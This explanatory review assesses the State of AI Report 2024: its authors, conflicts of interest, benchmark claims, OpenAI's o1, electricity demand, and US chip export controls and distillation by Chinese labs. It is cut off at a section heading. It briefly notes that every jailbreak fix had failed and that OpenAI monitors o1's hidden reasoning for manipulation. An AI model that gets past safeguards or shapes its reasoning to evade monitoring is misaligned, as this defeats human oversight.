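# State of AI Report 2024: its findings, its forecasts and how they held up

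## What the report is, who made it and how it was received

The State of AI Report 2024 is a slide deck of about 210 pages covering artificial intelligence from October 2023 to October 2024. Air Street Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, published it on 10 October 2024. The series began in 2018, and the firm's own publication, Air Street Press (2024), described this seventh edition as the biggest so far. Anyone may read and reuse it for free, with attribution. Of its five parts, research takes up 74 slides, industry 68, and politics and safety about 50 between them. The fifth part lists ten predictions for the following twelve months on one slide.

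Nathan Benaich and Alex Chalmers wrote the report. Benaich founded Air Street Capital and has a doctorate in cancer research. Chalmers wrote research and commentary for the firm, and had earlier advised technology companies and investors on policy at the consultancy Milltown Partners. Published accounts disagree about who wrote the report. *State of AI Report* (Benaich and Chalmers, 2024) lists both men under "About the authors", and both sign the closing slide. Benaich's reference page on the series' website, also titled *State of AI Report*, names him as the only author since 2023, but the deck's own credits are better evidence. *A Year of Contending Forces*, a review in the education company DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, wrongly credits Benaich and Ian Hogarth. Hogarth co-wrote the editions from 2018 to 2022 but has no author credit on this one.

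Benaich and Chalmers also thank twelve people for "critical review", without giving their employers or saying which slides each of them read. One of them, Corina Gurau, was a colleague, whom Air Street Capital (2023) had thanked as a member of its own team in the previous edition. This review falls far short of journal peer review, though it is more checking than most slide decks get.

### What it claims, and the terms it uses

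According to the executive summary, the best AI models had converged in ability until OpenAI's o1 reopened a gap, and Chinese labs kept climbing the rankings despite US limits on chip sales. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, had passed $3 trillion in value, and AI companies together had reached $9 trillion. A few were earning billions, but it was unclear how they would make a lasting profit. Global governance had stalled while the EU and some US states passed laws, and electricity was becoming a limit on growth. The feared effects on elections and jobs had not appeared at any scale. The summary also described a shift among companies that had recently warned of human extinction and were now focused on selling products. Governments were founding institutes to study AI risks, and every proposed fix for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) had failed.

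Much of this relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks that researchers use to score and compare models. For example, GSM8k consists of school mathematics problems, and MMLU of multiple-choice questions across dozens of academic subjects. Models train on text from the internet, which can include the test questions. Researchers call this contamination, and it can let a model score well by remembering answers it could not have worked out. One way to detect it is to write a new test in the same style and at the same difficulty, since a model that has learned the material should score about the same on both. Researchers at the data company Scale wrote such a test for GSM8k, and Benaich and Chalmers report that some models did significantly worse on it.

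Errors in the tests, by contrast, can lower scores. A University of Edinburgh team found mistakes in 57% of the MMLU virology questions it examined, so a model can lose marks for correct answers. Because of contamination and bad answer keys, a gap of two or three points between two companies' models may not reflect any difference in ability. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, scored higher than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on MMLU but lower on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the same test.

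Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard, run at the time by a group called LMSYS, on which users type any request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Thousands of votes produce a ranking. Nobody can memorise the test because it has no fixed questions, but writing style can influence the votes. In 2024 GPT-4o and the much smaller GPT-4o mini received the same score, and the small model ranked above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Benaich and Chalmers treat this as a warning about the leaderboard. They add that its limit on conversation length favours small models, which tend to do worse on long tasks.

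Compute means computing power. Training compute goes into building a model, while inference compute goes into each answer the model gives, so inference costs grow with every question. o1 drew attention because it used far more inference compute, writing out a chain of intermediate reasoning before it replied.

The last term is "open". A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training, and a company that publishes them lets anyone download and run the model, as Meta did with Llama. Benaich and Chalmers usually write "open source", though "open-weight" is more exact. They concede on one slide that people use "open source" for very different things, since a company may release the weights but withhold the training data or attach a restrictive licence.

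### How Benaich and Chalmers compiled it

Benaich (2024), in the launch post *State of AI Report 2024*, gave the aim as "to compile the most interesting things we've seen" and to start an informed conversation. That description is accurate. A typical slide has an opinionated headline, a short summary, and a few bullet points on somebody else's paper, news story or accounts. Benaich and Chalmers give no rule for choosing what to include.

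A collection like this is good evidence that particular things happened, because readers can check a slide about an experiment against the paper. It is much weaker evidence of how common something is or whether it is growing. The 2024 edition had the longest robotics section in the series, which Air Street Press attributed to an explosion of interest in the subject. That may well be right, but the section would also have grown if the authors had become more interested in robots, and without a selection rule readers can't distinguish the two explanations.

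One of the deck's most striking business figures has a similar weakness. Stripe, a payments company, looked at the 100 AI companies with the highest revenue among its customers. Those that reached $30 million in annualised revenue took 20 months on average, against 65 months for comparable companies selling subscription software. Because the sample includes only the most successful companies, the figure measures how fast they grew and not a typical start-up's chances, as Benaich (2024) now acknowledges in *State of AI Report 2024*, the archive page for the edition.

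Benaich and Chalmers also publish some data of their own, chiefly the Compute Index, which Air Street launched in 2022 with a data partner, Zeta Alpha. Part of the index lists the largest clusters, which are groups of chips wired together to work as one machine. In October 2024 Meta led with 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, followed by xAI with 100,000 and Tesla with 35,000. Air Street Capital's *State of AI Report Compute Index* describes the figures for large companies as "best available estimates".

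The rest of the index counts openly available research papers that mention a given chip. On this measure, researchers used Nvidia's chips 11 times as often as all its competitors' combined, down from 19 times a year earlier. Air Street Press' *91% of AI papers used NVIDIA in 2024* gives the full-year count as 44,389 papers for Nvidia and 1,702 for Google's TPU chips. The October figures were rough in places. The deck put the growth in TPU papers at 522%, compared with almost 1,000% in the final count.

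The 91% is Nvidia's share of the papers counted, not of the world's AI computing. A paper that used a single gaming card counts as much as one that used thousands of H100s, and Nvidia's total covers several models of gaming card. The index counts Google's use of its own chips only when someone publishes a paper about the work, and Benaich and Chalmers report that the leading labs had cut back on publishing. The index is a decent guide to the chips that researchers who publish have on their desks and in their university clusters.

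### The conflict of interest

Near the end of the deck, Benaich and Chalmers disclose that they invest in or advise some of the companies whose work they cite, and they refer readers to Air Street Capital's portfolio page. They don't mark the slides on which those companies appear. An April 2026 copy of the portfolio page lists Synthesia, ElevenLabs, Wayve, Profluent, Recursion, PolyAI, poolside and Stripe, all of which feature in the 2024 edition, though some of the holdings may be newer than the deck. A September 2024 speaker biography in MIT Technology Review already named Synthesia and Profluent among Benaich's investments.

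This conflict of interest matters most for claims about which young companies are doing well. Benaich and Chalmers call ElevenLabs the market leader in synthetic speech and report that 62% of Fortune 500 companies have at least one employee using it, which is a very low bar for adoption. They write that Synthesia, which makes videos with artificial presenters, "continues to grow exponentially". A stronger example is the slide on self-driving cars, which presents Waymo and Wayve as the two companies powering ahead. It cites Waymo's 100,000 paid trips a week, but for Wayve it cites only a $1.05 billion funding round and a British law that would allow driverless cars on the road in 2026. These statements may all be true, but a disinterested author might not have put the two companies side by side.

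The report's judgements about policy are also open to bias, since a venture investor generally does better when regulation is light and start-ups are easy to sell. Amazon's deal with Adept, another company on Air Street's list, was one of the "pseudo-acquisitions" the deck describes, in which a large company hires a start-up's team and pays its investors through a licence fee.

Conflicts of interest are much less of a concern in other parts of the deck. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are not on the portfolio list, so the authors had no obvious stake in how those companies' models ranked. They also criticise a company that is on the list, calling Graphcore, a British chip designer, "struggling". They calculate that the $6 billion investors had put into Nvidia's start-up challengers since 2016 was worth $31 billion by October 2024, and would have been worth $120 billion if invested in Nvidia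 shares.

Benaich calls the series independent, explaining that no AI vendor or lab sponsors it. That is true and has some value, but most readers will assume a broader kind of independence.

### Reception

Press coverage was favorable. Five days after publication, Kahn (2024) called the report "magisterial" in a *Fortune* article, *OpenAI's lead over other AI companies has largely vanished*. The article led with OpenAI's lost advantage, followed by the falling cost of running models and the revival of robotics.

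The Batch's editors covered more of the report, including the narrowing gap between the top models, the spread of models small enough to run on a phone, the boom in investment and the shift from buying start-ups to hiring their teams. They also noted that safety worries had moved from AI taking over the world to problems such as fake pornographic images of real people. They admired Benaich's habit of grading his own forecasts. Besides the slip over Hogarth's name, they probably made another mistake when they wrote that robotics took nearly 30% of all venture funding. According to the deck, the most actively funded AI categories are enterprise software, health, finance and marketing, while AI companies make up an unusually large share of robotics start-ups.

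On 14 November, Benaich spoke with Matt Turck, also a venture investor, in a 52-minute episode of The MAD Podcast, *State of AI 2024* (2024). The longest segment, nearly 13 minutes, covered the state of the leading models. The episode's description began with the industry's shift from arguing about existential risk a year earlier to racing to make money. Benaich also discussed the labs' revenues, the difficulties facing humanoid robots, and the chance that a generative AI app would top Apple's charts in 2025. Air Street Press' follow-up essay, *Vibe shifts*, observed that the debate about existential risk had cooled in the same year that the report carried its longest section yet on safety research.

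Substantial criticism was scarce. Dubach (2025), in *The State of AI Report 2025*, complained of investor bias, but was criticising the following year's edition. The best objections to the 2024 deck are in a blogger's reading notes, ndurner's *The State of AI report 2024 is available*. A chart in the deck shows the price of using OpenAI's models falling 100-fold and the price of Anthropic's falling 60-fold. ndurner pointed out that the first figure compares the original GPT-4 with a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, and the second compares Claude 3 Opus with the smaller Claude 3 Haiku.

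The objection is correct, and the figure did mislead people. Kahn reported that GPT-4o itself had become 100 times cheaper than GPT-4, and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Lead Over Other AI Companies Has Largely Vanished* repeated it. The prices in the deck show that this is wrong. OpenAI charged $60 for a million tokens (fragments of words) of output from the preview version of o1, which Benaich and Chalmers put at three to four times the price of GPT-4o. GPT-4o therefore cost $15 to $20, and a hundredfold fall would mean that GPT-4 had once cost at least $1,500, far more than it ever did.

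The OpenAI comparison still has some merit. If a new small model can do what the old large one did, the price of that ability has fallen sharply. The Anthropic comparison is harder to defend, because Opus and Haiku are the large and small models of the same generation.

ndurner also doubted the headline that Meta's Llama 3 had closed the gap between open and closed models. On MLE-bench, a new OpenAI test of machine-learning engineering, the largest Llama model did significantly worse than its closed rivals.

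## Model convergence, o1 and the demand for electricity

ndurner's doubt about Llama belongs to a larger question: whether the leading models of 2024 really had become about as good as one another. Benaich and Chalmers use "converge" in a narrow sense. GPT-4 had been far ahead for much of the year. By October Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 and xAI's Grok 2 had almost caught up, and the best-funded labs were scoring within a few percentage points of each other on individual capabilities. The two authors put this down to similar designs and overlapping training data, and thought that the labs would increasingly have to compete on features and products.

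The convergence claim is about scores, and two models can have nearly the same score without being equally able, especially when a test is too easy. By June 2024 the top models had reported scores above 95% on GSM8k, the school mathematics test, so no rival could beat them by more than five points. OpenAI wrote in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that introduced o1, that GSM8k and a harder test called MATH no longer told the best models apart. Small gaps near the top can also hide large differences in reliability, since a model that scores 95% makes half as many mistakes as one that scores 90%.

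### Testing the convergence claim

Harder tests tend to show larger gaps between models. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 88% on MMLU, while *MMLU-Pro* (2024), the paper that introduced a harder version of the test, reported 72.6% on that version. This was the best result at the time, 16 points ahead of Llama 3 70B, the strongest of the leading open-weight models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released later in the same month as the paper, scored higher than GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro but lower on the original MMLU.

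Benaich and Chalmers suspect that many small differences of this kind come from how people run the tests. The difference between Claude and GPT-4o was probably real, though modest. *MMLU-Pro+* (2024) compared models on MMLU-Pro and on a variant in which some questions have more than one right answer. Claude beat GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro, and GPT-4o's score dropped more on the variant than any other model's.

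Contamination explains little of the convergence at the top. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a test that Scale built to check GSM8k. Human annotators wrote its 1,205 problems without help from any language model. To check that the two tests were equally hard, the researchers timed other people on both, and they solved about four problems in 15 minutes on each. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, with the most consistent drops in Microsoft's Phi family and Mistral's models. GPT, Claude and Gemini showed little or no drop.

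The slide on this experiment mentions only that some models did much worse. It omits that contamination inflated the leaders' scores little, if at all, on this test. The result matters more for the deck's claim that phone-sized models such as phi-3.5-mini compete with larger ones, because earlier Phi models were among those with inflated scores. Those models had still learned some mathematics. Phi-2's score dropped by 6%, but it solved more than half of the new problems.

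The strange tie between GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on Chatbot Arena has a fairly good explanation in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). LMSYS normally gives each model a strength, β, which it estimates from the votes. The further β for model A is above β for model B, the likelier users are to prefer A's answer. For this analysis it added a term for style, so that A's chance of winning depends on

(β_A − β_B) + γz

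where z measures how much longer or more heavily formatted A's answer is, and γ measures how much that sways the voters. Length had a coefficient of 0.249, while the largest of the others, for bulleted or numbered lists, was 0.031. After LMSYS removed the effect of style, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th. The May version of GPT-4o rose from 5th to 2nd, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th.

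So the small model owed much of its rank to its writing style. LMSYS admits that the correction may go too far, because an answer is sometimes longer for a good reason, such as including the working. But the big labs' models stayed close together after the correction, and the odd result that had made people distrust the leaderboard mostly disappeared.

### Had Llama closed the gap?

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on more than 16,000 H100 chips, also did well on the Arena. It held 6th place after the correction for style and came 3rd on difficult prompts. This supports the claim that an open-weight model had caught up, at least for answering questions in conversation.

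*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tests AI models on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model from a dataset. Each AI model had up to 24 hours and one graphics chip per competition, and worked through a program called AIDE, which kept prompting it to improve its code. The main score is the share of attempts that would have won at least a bronze medal against the original human entrants.

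| Model | Attempts with a valid entry | Attempts that won a medal | Medals per valid entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 82.8% | 16.9% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 54.9% | 8.7% | 16% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.1% | 7.6% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 27.3% | 3.0% | 11% |

The last column shows medals per valid entry. GPT-4o and Claude score within the margin of error of each other. Because neither is near the maximum score, this is better evidence of convergence between OpenAI and Anthropic than near-ties on MMLU.

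Llama won about a third as many medals as GPT-4o, mainly because nearly three quarters of its attempts ended without a valid entry. Its valid entries were also somewhat worse than GPT-4o's. Llama answers questions about as well as its rivals, but it still lags behind them for anyone who needs a model to finish a day's work reliably.

This is only one test, and the software around the model greatly affects the score. GPT-4o's score fell from 8.7% to 0.8% when Chan and colleagues replaced AIDE with another program, so Llama might have scored much higher with a setup better suited to it. Still, the deck's headline was too strong. Benaich now writes on the archive page that Llama could "compete near the proprietary frontier", which seems about right, although the page's introduction still describes open models as closing the gap.

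### How o1 works and what it scored

Before o1, language models usually started on their answers straight away. Users had found that telling a model to think step by step improved its results, a trick that Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, traces to a paper from May 2022. OpenAI trained o1 to think this way without being prompted, and to do it well.

OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning. In outline, the model attempts a problem by writing out a chain of thought, successful attempts earn rewards, and training adjusts the model's weights to make similar reasoning more likely. OpenAI doesn't explain in its post how it set the rewards, but it reports that o1 learned to notice its own mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones, and try a different approach when the first wasn't working.

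The extra inference compute goes into the chain of thought that o1 writes before each answer. Users see only a summary of this reasoning, partly because OpenAI wanted to keep a competitive advantage. OpenAI also wanted to be able to monitor the raw reasoning for signs of manipulation, and thought this would work only if it did not train the model to make its reasoning presentable.

OpenAI's charts show accuracy rising with both the amount of reinforcement learning and the time spent on each answer. Both charts use a logarithmic scale for computation, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the computation. Benaich and Chalmers aren't quite right to describe o1 as "shifting" compute from training to inference, because o1 depends on both, and its reinforcement learning is itself a large amount of training.

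The State of AI Report 2024 gives o1's score on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students, as 83.83, against 13.4 for GPT-4o. OpenAI's own figure for o1 is 83.3, which matches 25 right answers out of 30, so 83.83 is probably a typo. More importantly, both models attempted every problem 64 times, and OpenAI marked only the answer each model gave most often.

| Model | One attempt | Vote over 64 attempts |
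|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |

The slide also pairs one model's score with another's prices. The 83.3% is the score of the full o1, which OpenAI had not yet released, while the prices are for o1-preview, the early version customers could use. For someone who asked each question once in October 2024, the relevant comparison was 44.6% against 9.3%. That is still nearly five times as high, and the report was right that OpenAI had reopened a lead.

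However, o1's lead over GPT-4o varied widely between tests. On MMLU, o1 scored 90.8% and GPT-4o 88%, a difference small enough to count as convergence under the report's definition. On AIME, the two models were 65 points apart. Much of the apparent convergence of 2024 may therefore have come from tests on which scores were already near the maximum, leaving little room for a difference.

The improvement was smaller or absent outside mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI's human graders did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o on some writing tasks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results* reports only modest scores for o1 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that people find fairly easy. Benaich and Chalmers add that o1 was still weak at some spatial reasoning and hopeless at chess.

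### What an answer cost

OpenAI's *o1 Preview* reference page lists the model at $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o cost $5 and $15, so the deck's multiple of three to four is correct for that version. But OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs* (2024) had announced a new version in August at $2.50 and $10. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT-4o API Pricing is confusing* (michael.gredenberg, 2024), a user replied that the standard "gpt-4o" name would switch to the cheaper version on 2 October. A notice from edwinarbus on the same forum confirms the switch. If it happened on schedule, o1-preview cost six times as much per token as standard GPT-4o when the report came out on 10 October.

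Even six times is far too low for a whole answer. OpenAI charges for the hidden chain of thought as output, as Willison pointed out on the day of the launch, so customers pay for thousands of tokens that they never see. Suppose a question is 500 tokens long and the answer is another 500. GPT-4o would have cost $0.01 at the old prices and about $0.006 at the new ones. If o1-preview also wrote 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the bill would have been

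500 × $15/1,000,000 + 10,500 × $60/1,000,000 = $0.0075 + $0.63 ≈ $0.64

That is 64 times the cost of GPT-4o at the old prices and about 100 times at the new ones. The amount of reasoning varied a lot, and an easy question would have cost much less. OpenAI suggested allowing about 25,000 tokens for hard questions, which would bring the total to $1.54. The voting behind the 83.3% would cost about $41 per problem at the same prices, assuming 64 attempts with 10,000 reasoning tokens each.

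One alternative was to let a cheaper model try several times. In experiments by Chan and colleagues, GPT-4o won a medal in 17% of the competitions when it had six attempts at each, which matches o1-preview's result with a single attempt. But GPT-4o was credited with a medal if any of its six attempts earned one. A real user would need a way to tell which attempt to submit, which is easy for code with good tests but hard for most other things.

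o1's price did not stay typical for long. OpenAI announced a successor, o3, in December 2024. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) gives it 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. On the programming site Codeforces it reached a rating of 2,727 by voting over an undisclosed number of attempts, while o1 had reached 1,673. The same article expected the smaller o3-mini to have more effect on most users, because it beat o1 at a much lower cost. OpenAI lists o3-mini at $1.10 per million input tokens, against $15 for o1. Willison had predicted that other labs would copy the technique, including those that publish their weights, and China's DeepSeek did so with R1 in January 2025.

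### The electricity argument

Longer answers need more electricity. In the example above, o1-preview writes 21 times as many tokens as GPT-4o. Energy per token varies with the model and the chip, so electricity use may not rise 21-fold, but it very likely rises a lot. Benaich and Chalmers don't make this connection. Their slides on power are in the politics section and cover company emissions and the size of planned data centres.

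The State of AI Report 2024 first cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that data centres' demand for power will grow by 160% by 2030, to 2.6 times its starting level. That is about 15% to 17% a year over six or seven years. The forecast covers all data centres, not only those used for AI, and Goldman noted that demand had been rising sharply before the boom in generative AI.

Google's greenhouse gas emissions had risen 48% since 2019, and Microsoft's carbon emissions had risen 30% since 2020. These figures are weak evidence about AI because both periods begin at least two years before ChatGPT appeared, and both totals cover the whole company, as Benaich now acknowledges. Emissions are also a poor measure of electricity use, because they depend on where the power comes from. For example, Microsoft agreed to buy all the output of the revived Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which would let it use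 far more electricity with little effect on its emissions.

More than half of the renewable energy that Amazon and Microsoft count comes from buying clean energy certificates, which critics argue don't represent emissions accurately. Technology companies were also trying to influence a review of the accounting rules. Even so, the figures show that both companies were moving away from their climate targets. Rising use of compute is the cause, according to the slide's headline. This is plausible, but company-wide totals can't establish it.

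Figures for individual sites are a better guide to what AI itself might require. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that data centres of the time used 50 to 100 megawatts, and that continued exponential growth might call for sites of one gigawatt, 10 to 20 times as much and close to the output of a large nuclear plant. Microsoft and OpenAI's planned Stargate supercomputer might need as much as five gigawatts, according to an internal estimate. Benaich and Chalmers compare this with the Grand Coulee Dam, the biggest power plant in the United States, at 6.8 gigawatts. The comparison makes Stargate look much easier to supply than it would be, because 6.8 gigawatts is the dam's maximum output and it usually produces far less, while a data centre runs day and night. Five gigawatts for a full year is about 44 terawatt-hours, roughly twice what the dam generates in a typical year.

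Both numbers described what companies might want, and in 2024 nobody could be sure that anyone would build such sites. There was stronger evidence of existing limits. Ireland, Germany, Singapore, China and the Netherlands had restricted data centres over concerns about capacity, and builders were waiting years for back-up generators and cooling equipment. xAI was thought to be running its cluster of 100,000 H100s on gas generators. The slide's headline, that energy infrastructure "begins to buckle", goes further than the evidence. The queues and restrictions show that the grid couldn't connect new customers as fast as they arrived, but none of the examples involves a grid failing.

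One response was to divide a model's training among several sites. This would spread the demand for electricity rather than reduce it, but no single site would need a power station's worth. It is difficult because the chips normally have to exchange results constantly. Google DeepMind's method, DiLoCo, lets each group of chips run many training steps before sharing its results. With eight groups, it cut communication 500-fold. The start-up Prime Intellect reproduced the method on models with a billion parameters, but Llama 3.1 had 405 billion, so in October 2024 it was unclear whether DiLoCo would work at full scale.

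Better chips could reduce the demand for electricity. Nvidia claimed that its new Blackwell chips would do some work for as little as a twenty-fifth of the cost and energy an H100 needs. Customers rarely get a vendor's best case, and more efficient chips don't necessarily lower total electricity use. OpenAI had just shown that a model's answers kept improving as it used more computation on them, which gave every lab a reason to put any savings into more computation.

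## Chip export controls on China and government AI safety institutes

The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Benaich and Chalmers judged the policy a failure, writing in their executive summary that US sanctions "fail to stop" Chinese models from climbing the leaderboards. Export controls work only if Chinese labs can't get the chips some other way. Benaich and Chalmers were more hopeful about the new government institutes that test AI models for dangerous abilities, though an institute can test an unreleased model only if the company that built it agrees.

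### The case that the controls failed

Chinese models had climbed the rankings by 2024, when DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and 01.AI all held strong places on Chatbot Arena, with especially good results in mathematics and coding. Benaich and Chalmers attributed this partly to labs that were short of chips learning to get more out of each one.

DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention is a good example. A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. To avoid repeating calculations, the chip stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token. In a long conversation, these lists take up much of the chip's memory. DeepSeek's models store one much shorter list per token and reconstruct the keys and values from it, so the same chip can handle longer conversations, or more of them at once.

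The controls also let Nvidia sell China the H20, a chip designed to comply with them. Nvidia expected to sell $12 billion worth. The H20 has much less raw computing power than an H100, but according to the State of AI Report it runs language models 20% faster, because Nvidia optimised it for inference. The limit on raw computing power was therefore poorly suited to models like o1, which rely heavily on computation during inference.

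Chinese companies could also rent chips that they weren't allowed to import. ByteDance legally rented H100s from Oracle in the United States. Others turned to smugglers. One Malaysian broker installed 2,400 H100s in a data centre near Singapore, waited for Nvidia's inspectors to check them, and then shipped them to China through Hong Kong. A Hong Kong dealer bought 4,800 H100s for $180 million and sold them to a Chinese buyer for $230 million.

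Other slides in the deck weaken the argument. The best Chinese models matched only the second tier of American ones, although they challenged the leaders on some tasks. Chinese factories also could not make up the shortage. The specifications of Huawei's Ascend 910B nearly matched those of Nvidia's A100, then four years old, but four out of five Ascend chips were reportedly defective.

### What would have happened without the controls?

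Hardly any trade restriction could meet the standard implied by "fail to stop". It would be more useful to compare what Chinese labs achieved with what they would have achieved if they could have bought all the chips they wanted. Benaich and Chalmers don't attempt this comparison, though some of their evidence helps with it.

The Hong Kong dealer's markup was 28%. Buyers wouldn't pay that much extra for chips they could order from the manufacturer, so the controls had made H100s scarce. A rich company can afford the markup, so the limit on quantity probably hurt more. The two smuggled shipments totalled 7,200 chips, while Meta alone had 350,000 H100s. China's share of Nvidia's data-centre business also fell from 20% to the mid-single digits, but Nvidia's sales elsewhere were growing so fast that the share could have fallen without any drop in Chinese purchases.

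Export controls gave DeepSeek a strong reason to save memory, which partly supports the sceptics' argument that controls backfire by forcing China to innovate. But DeepSeek published its methods, so American labs could use them too, and on far more chips. With unlimited hardware, Chinese labs would probably have been less efficient but further ahead.

### DeepSeek-R1

Three months after the deck came out, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 made the "second tier" finding look dated. By 24 January 2025, R1 was tied for first place with o1 and a Gemini model in Chatbot Arena's style-corrected ranking.

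Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how they trained it. They began with a version called R1-Zero, which learned from questions with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and coding. For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and each answer earned a reward r for being correct and in the right format. The researchers then calculated how much better or worse each answer was than the rest of its group:

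A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes reasoning with a positive A more likely and reasoning with a negative A less likely. The usual method needs a second model, about as large as the first, to estimate how well an answer will turn out. Comparing the answers with each other makes the second model unnecessary. R1-Zero's score on AIME, the high-school mathematics exam, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1 went through further rounds of training to make its reasoning readable and the model more useful for everyday requests.

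The January paper gave no figures for cost or hardware. According to heise online's *Deepseek-R1*, DeepSeek supplied them during peer review at *Nature*, which published the paper that September. R1-Zero took 198 hours on 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips, and R1 took about 80 more hours. Including data preparation, the total was 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour.

The $294,000 covers only the last stage. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the base model cost about another $6 million. The figure also leaves out salaries and the trial runs on a smaller model, for which DeepSeek used A100s.

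The type of chip matters more to the argument about export controls than the price. Nvidia made the H800 for China to comply with the original rules, and the US banned its sale there in 2023. R1 was trained on H800s, so it is good evidence that the original rules had a loophole. It is poor evidence about the stricter rules that followed, and no evidence that a Chinese lab could manage without Nvidia.

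Guo and colleagues compare R1 with the December 2024 version of o1, which was better than the one OpenAI had described in September:

| Benchmark | What it tests | o1 | R1 | R1's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 63.4 | 65.9 | +2.5 |
| DROP | Reading comprehension | 90.2 | 92.2 | +2.0 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics | 96.4 | 97.3 | +0.9 |
| AIME 2024 | Mathematics | 79.2 | 79.8 | +0.6 |
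| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software | 48.9 | 49.2 | +0.3 |
| Codeforces, percentile | Programming contests | 96.6 | 96.3 | −0.3 |
| Codeforces, rating | Programming contests | 2,061 | 2,029 | −32 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 91.8 | 90.8 | −1.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 75.7 | 71.5 | −4.2 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code | 61.7 | 53.3 | −8.4 |
| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | 47.0 | 30.1 | −16.9 |

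R1 and o1 each lead on five of the ten tests, but R1's largest lead is 2.5 points and o1's is almost 17. On AIME, which has 30 problems, R1's lead is less than a fifth of one problem. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had difficulty using the model from mainland China, so the two companies may not have run the tests in the same way. R1 was about equal to o1 in mathematics and contest programming, and clearly worse at recalling facts and editing code. OpenAI had already announced o3, which was about to supersede o1.

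### Chips, distillation and the gap in late 2026

In 2025 the US began requiring licences for the H20 and within months agreed to grant them. It largely didn't restrict overseas chip rental until 16 November 2026, when the Commerce Department announced a rule on chips for foreign data centres. According to *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026), suppliers will need a licence if a data centre outside the US gives companies from China and other embargoed countries more computing power than about 750 H100s. ByteDance's arrangement with Oracle was inside the US, so the rule as Cornelißen describes it wouldn't cover the deck's main example.

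The Commerce Department also tightened licensing for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and a Chinese company, Megaspeed. Some of those chips may have gone to China, and the reported deals are far larger than the smuggling cases of 2024.

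R1's final training, on 512 chips, would fit under the new threshold if an H800 is about as fast as an H100. The base model would be harder to train under it, because $6 million at $2 per chip-hour pays for three million chip-hours, which would take five and a half months on 750 chips.

The rule may already be having an effect. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Cornelißen adds that Nvidia chips abroad were reportedly decisive for Moonshot's Kimi K3, and that Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, has postponed its next flagship from November to the end of the year or later. This is the closest thing available to an estimate of how much the chips matter, but it comes from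 unnamed insiders, and the same labs were losing access to American models at about the same time.

They wanted those models for distillation, training one model on the output of a stronger one. Benaich and Chalmers had treated distillation as a fashionable way to make small models, and most of their examples were companies distilling their own models. A Chinese lab can also use it to benefit from American computing without importing the chips.

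AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. In September 2026 US authorities accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. One US official said Washington considers this the main reason the gap between US and Chinese AI has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data.

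Both sides can find support in R1. Guo and colleagues admit that the web pages used to train their base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though they say they didn't include any on purpose. But R1-Zero's improvement on AIME came from reinforcement learning without worked solutions to copy, so distillation can't easily explain all of it.

Blocking a lab from distilling one company's models may just lead it to distill another's. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) describes the lab making this switch after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. Some prominent American developers also build products on Chinese open models, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026).

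At the end of 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are some months behind the best public American models. The leading American labs also have stronger models that they haven't released, so the real gap is wider. The deck's claim that controls "fail to stop" Chinese models has held up. The controls have probably slowed Chinese model development, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

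### The institutes in 2024

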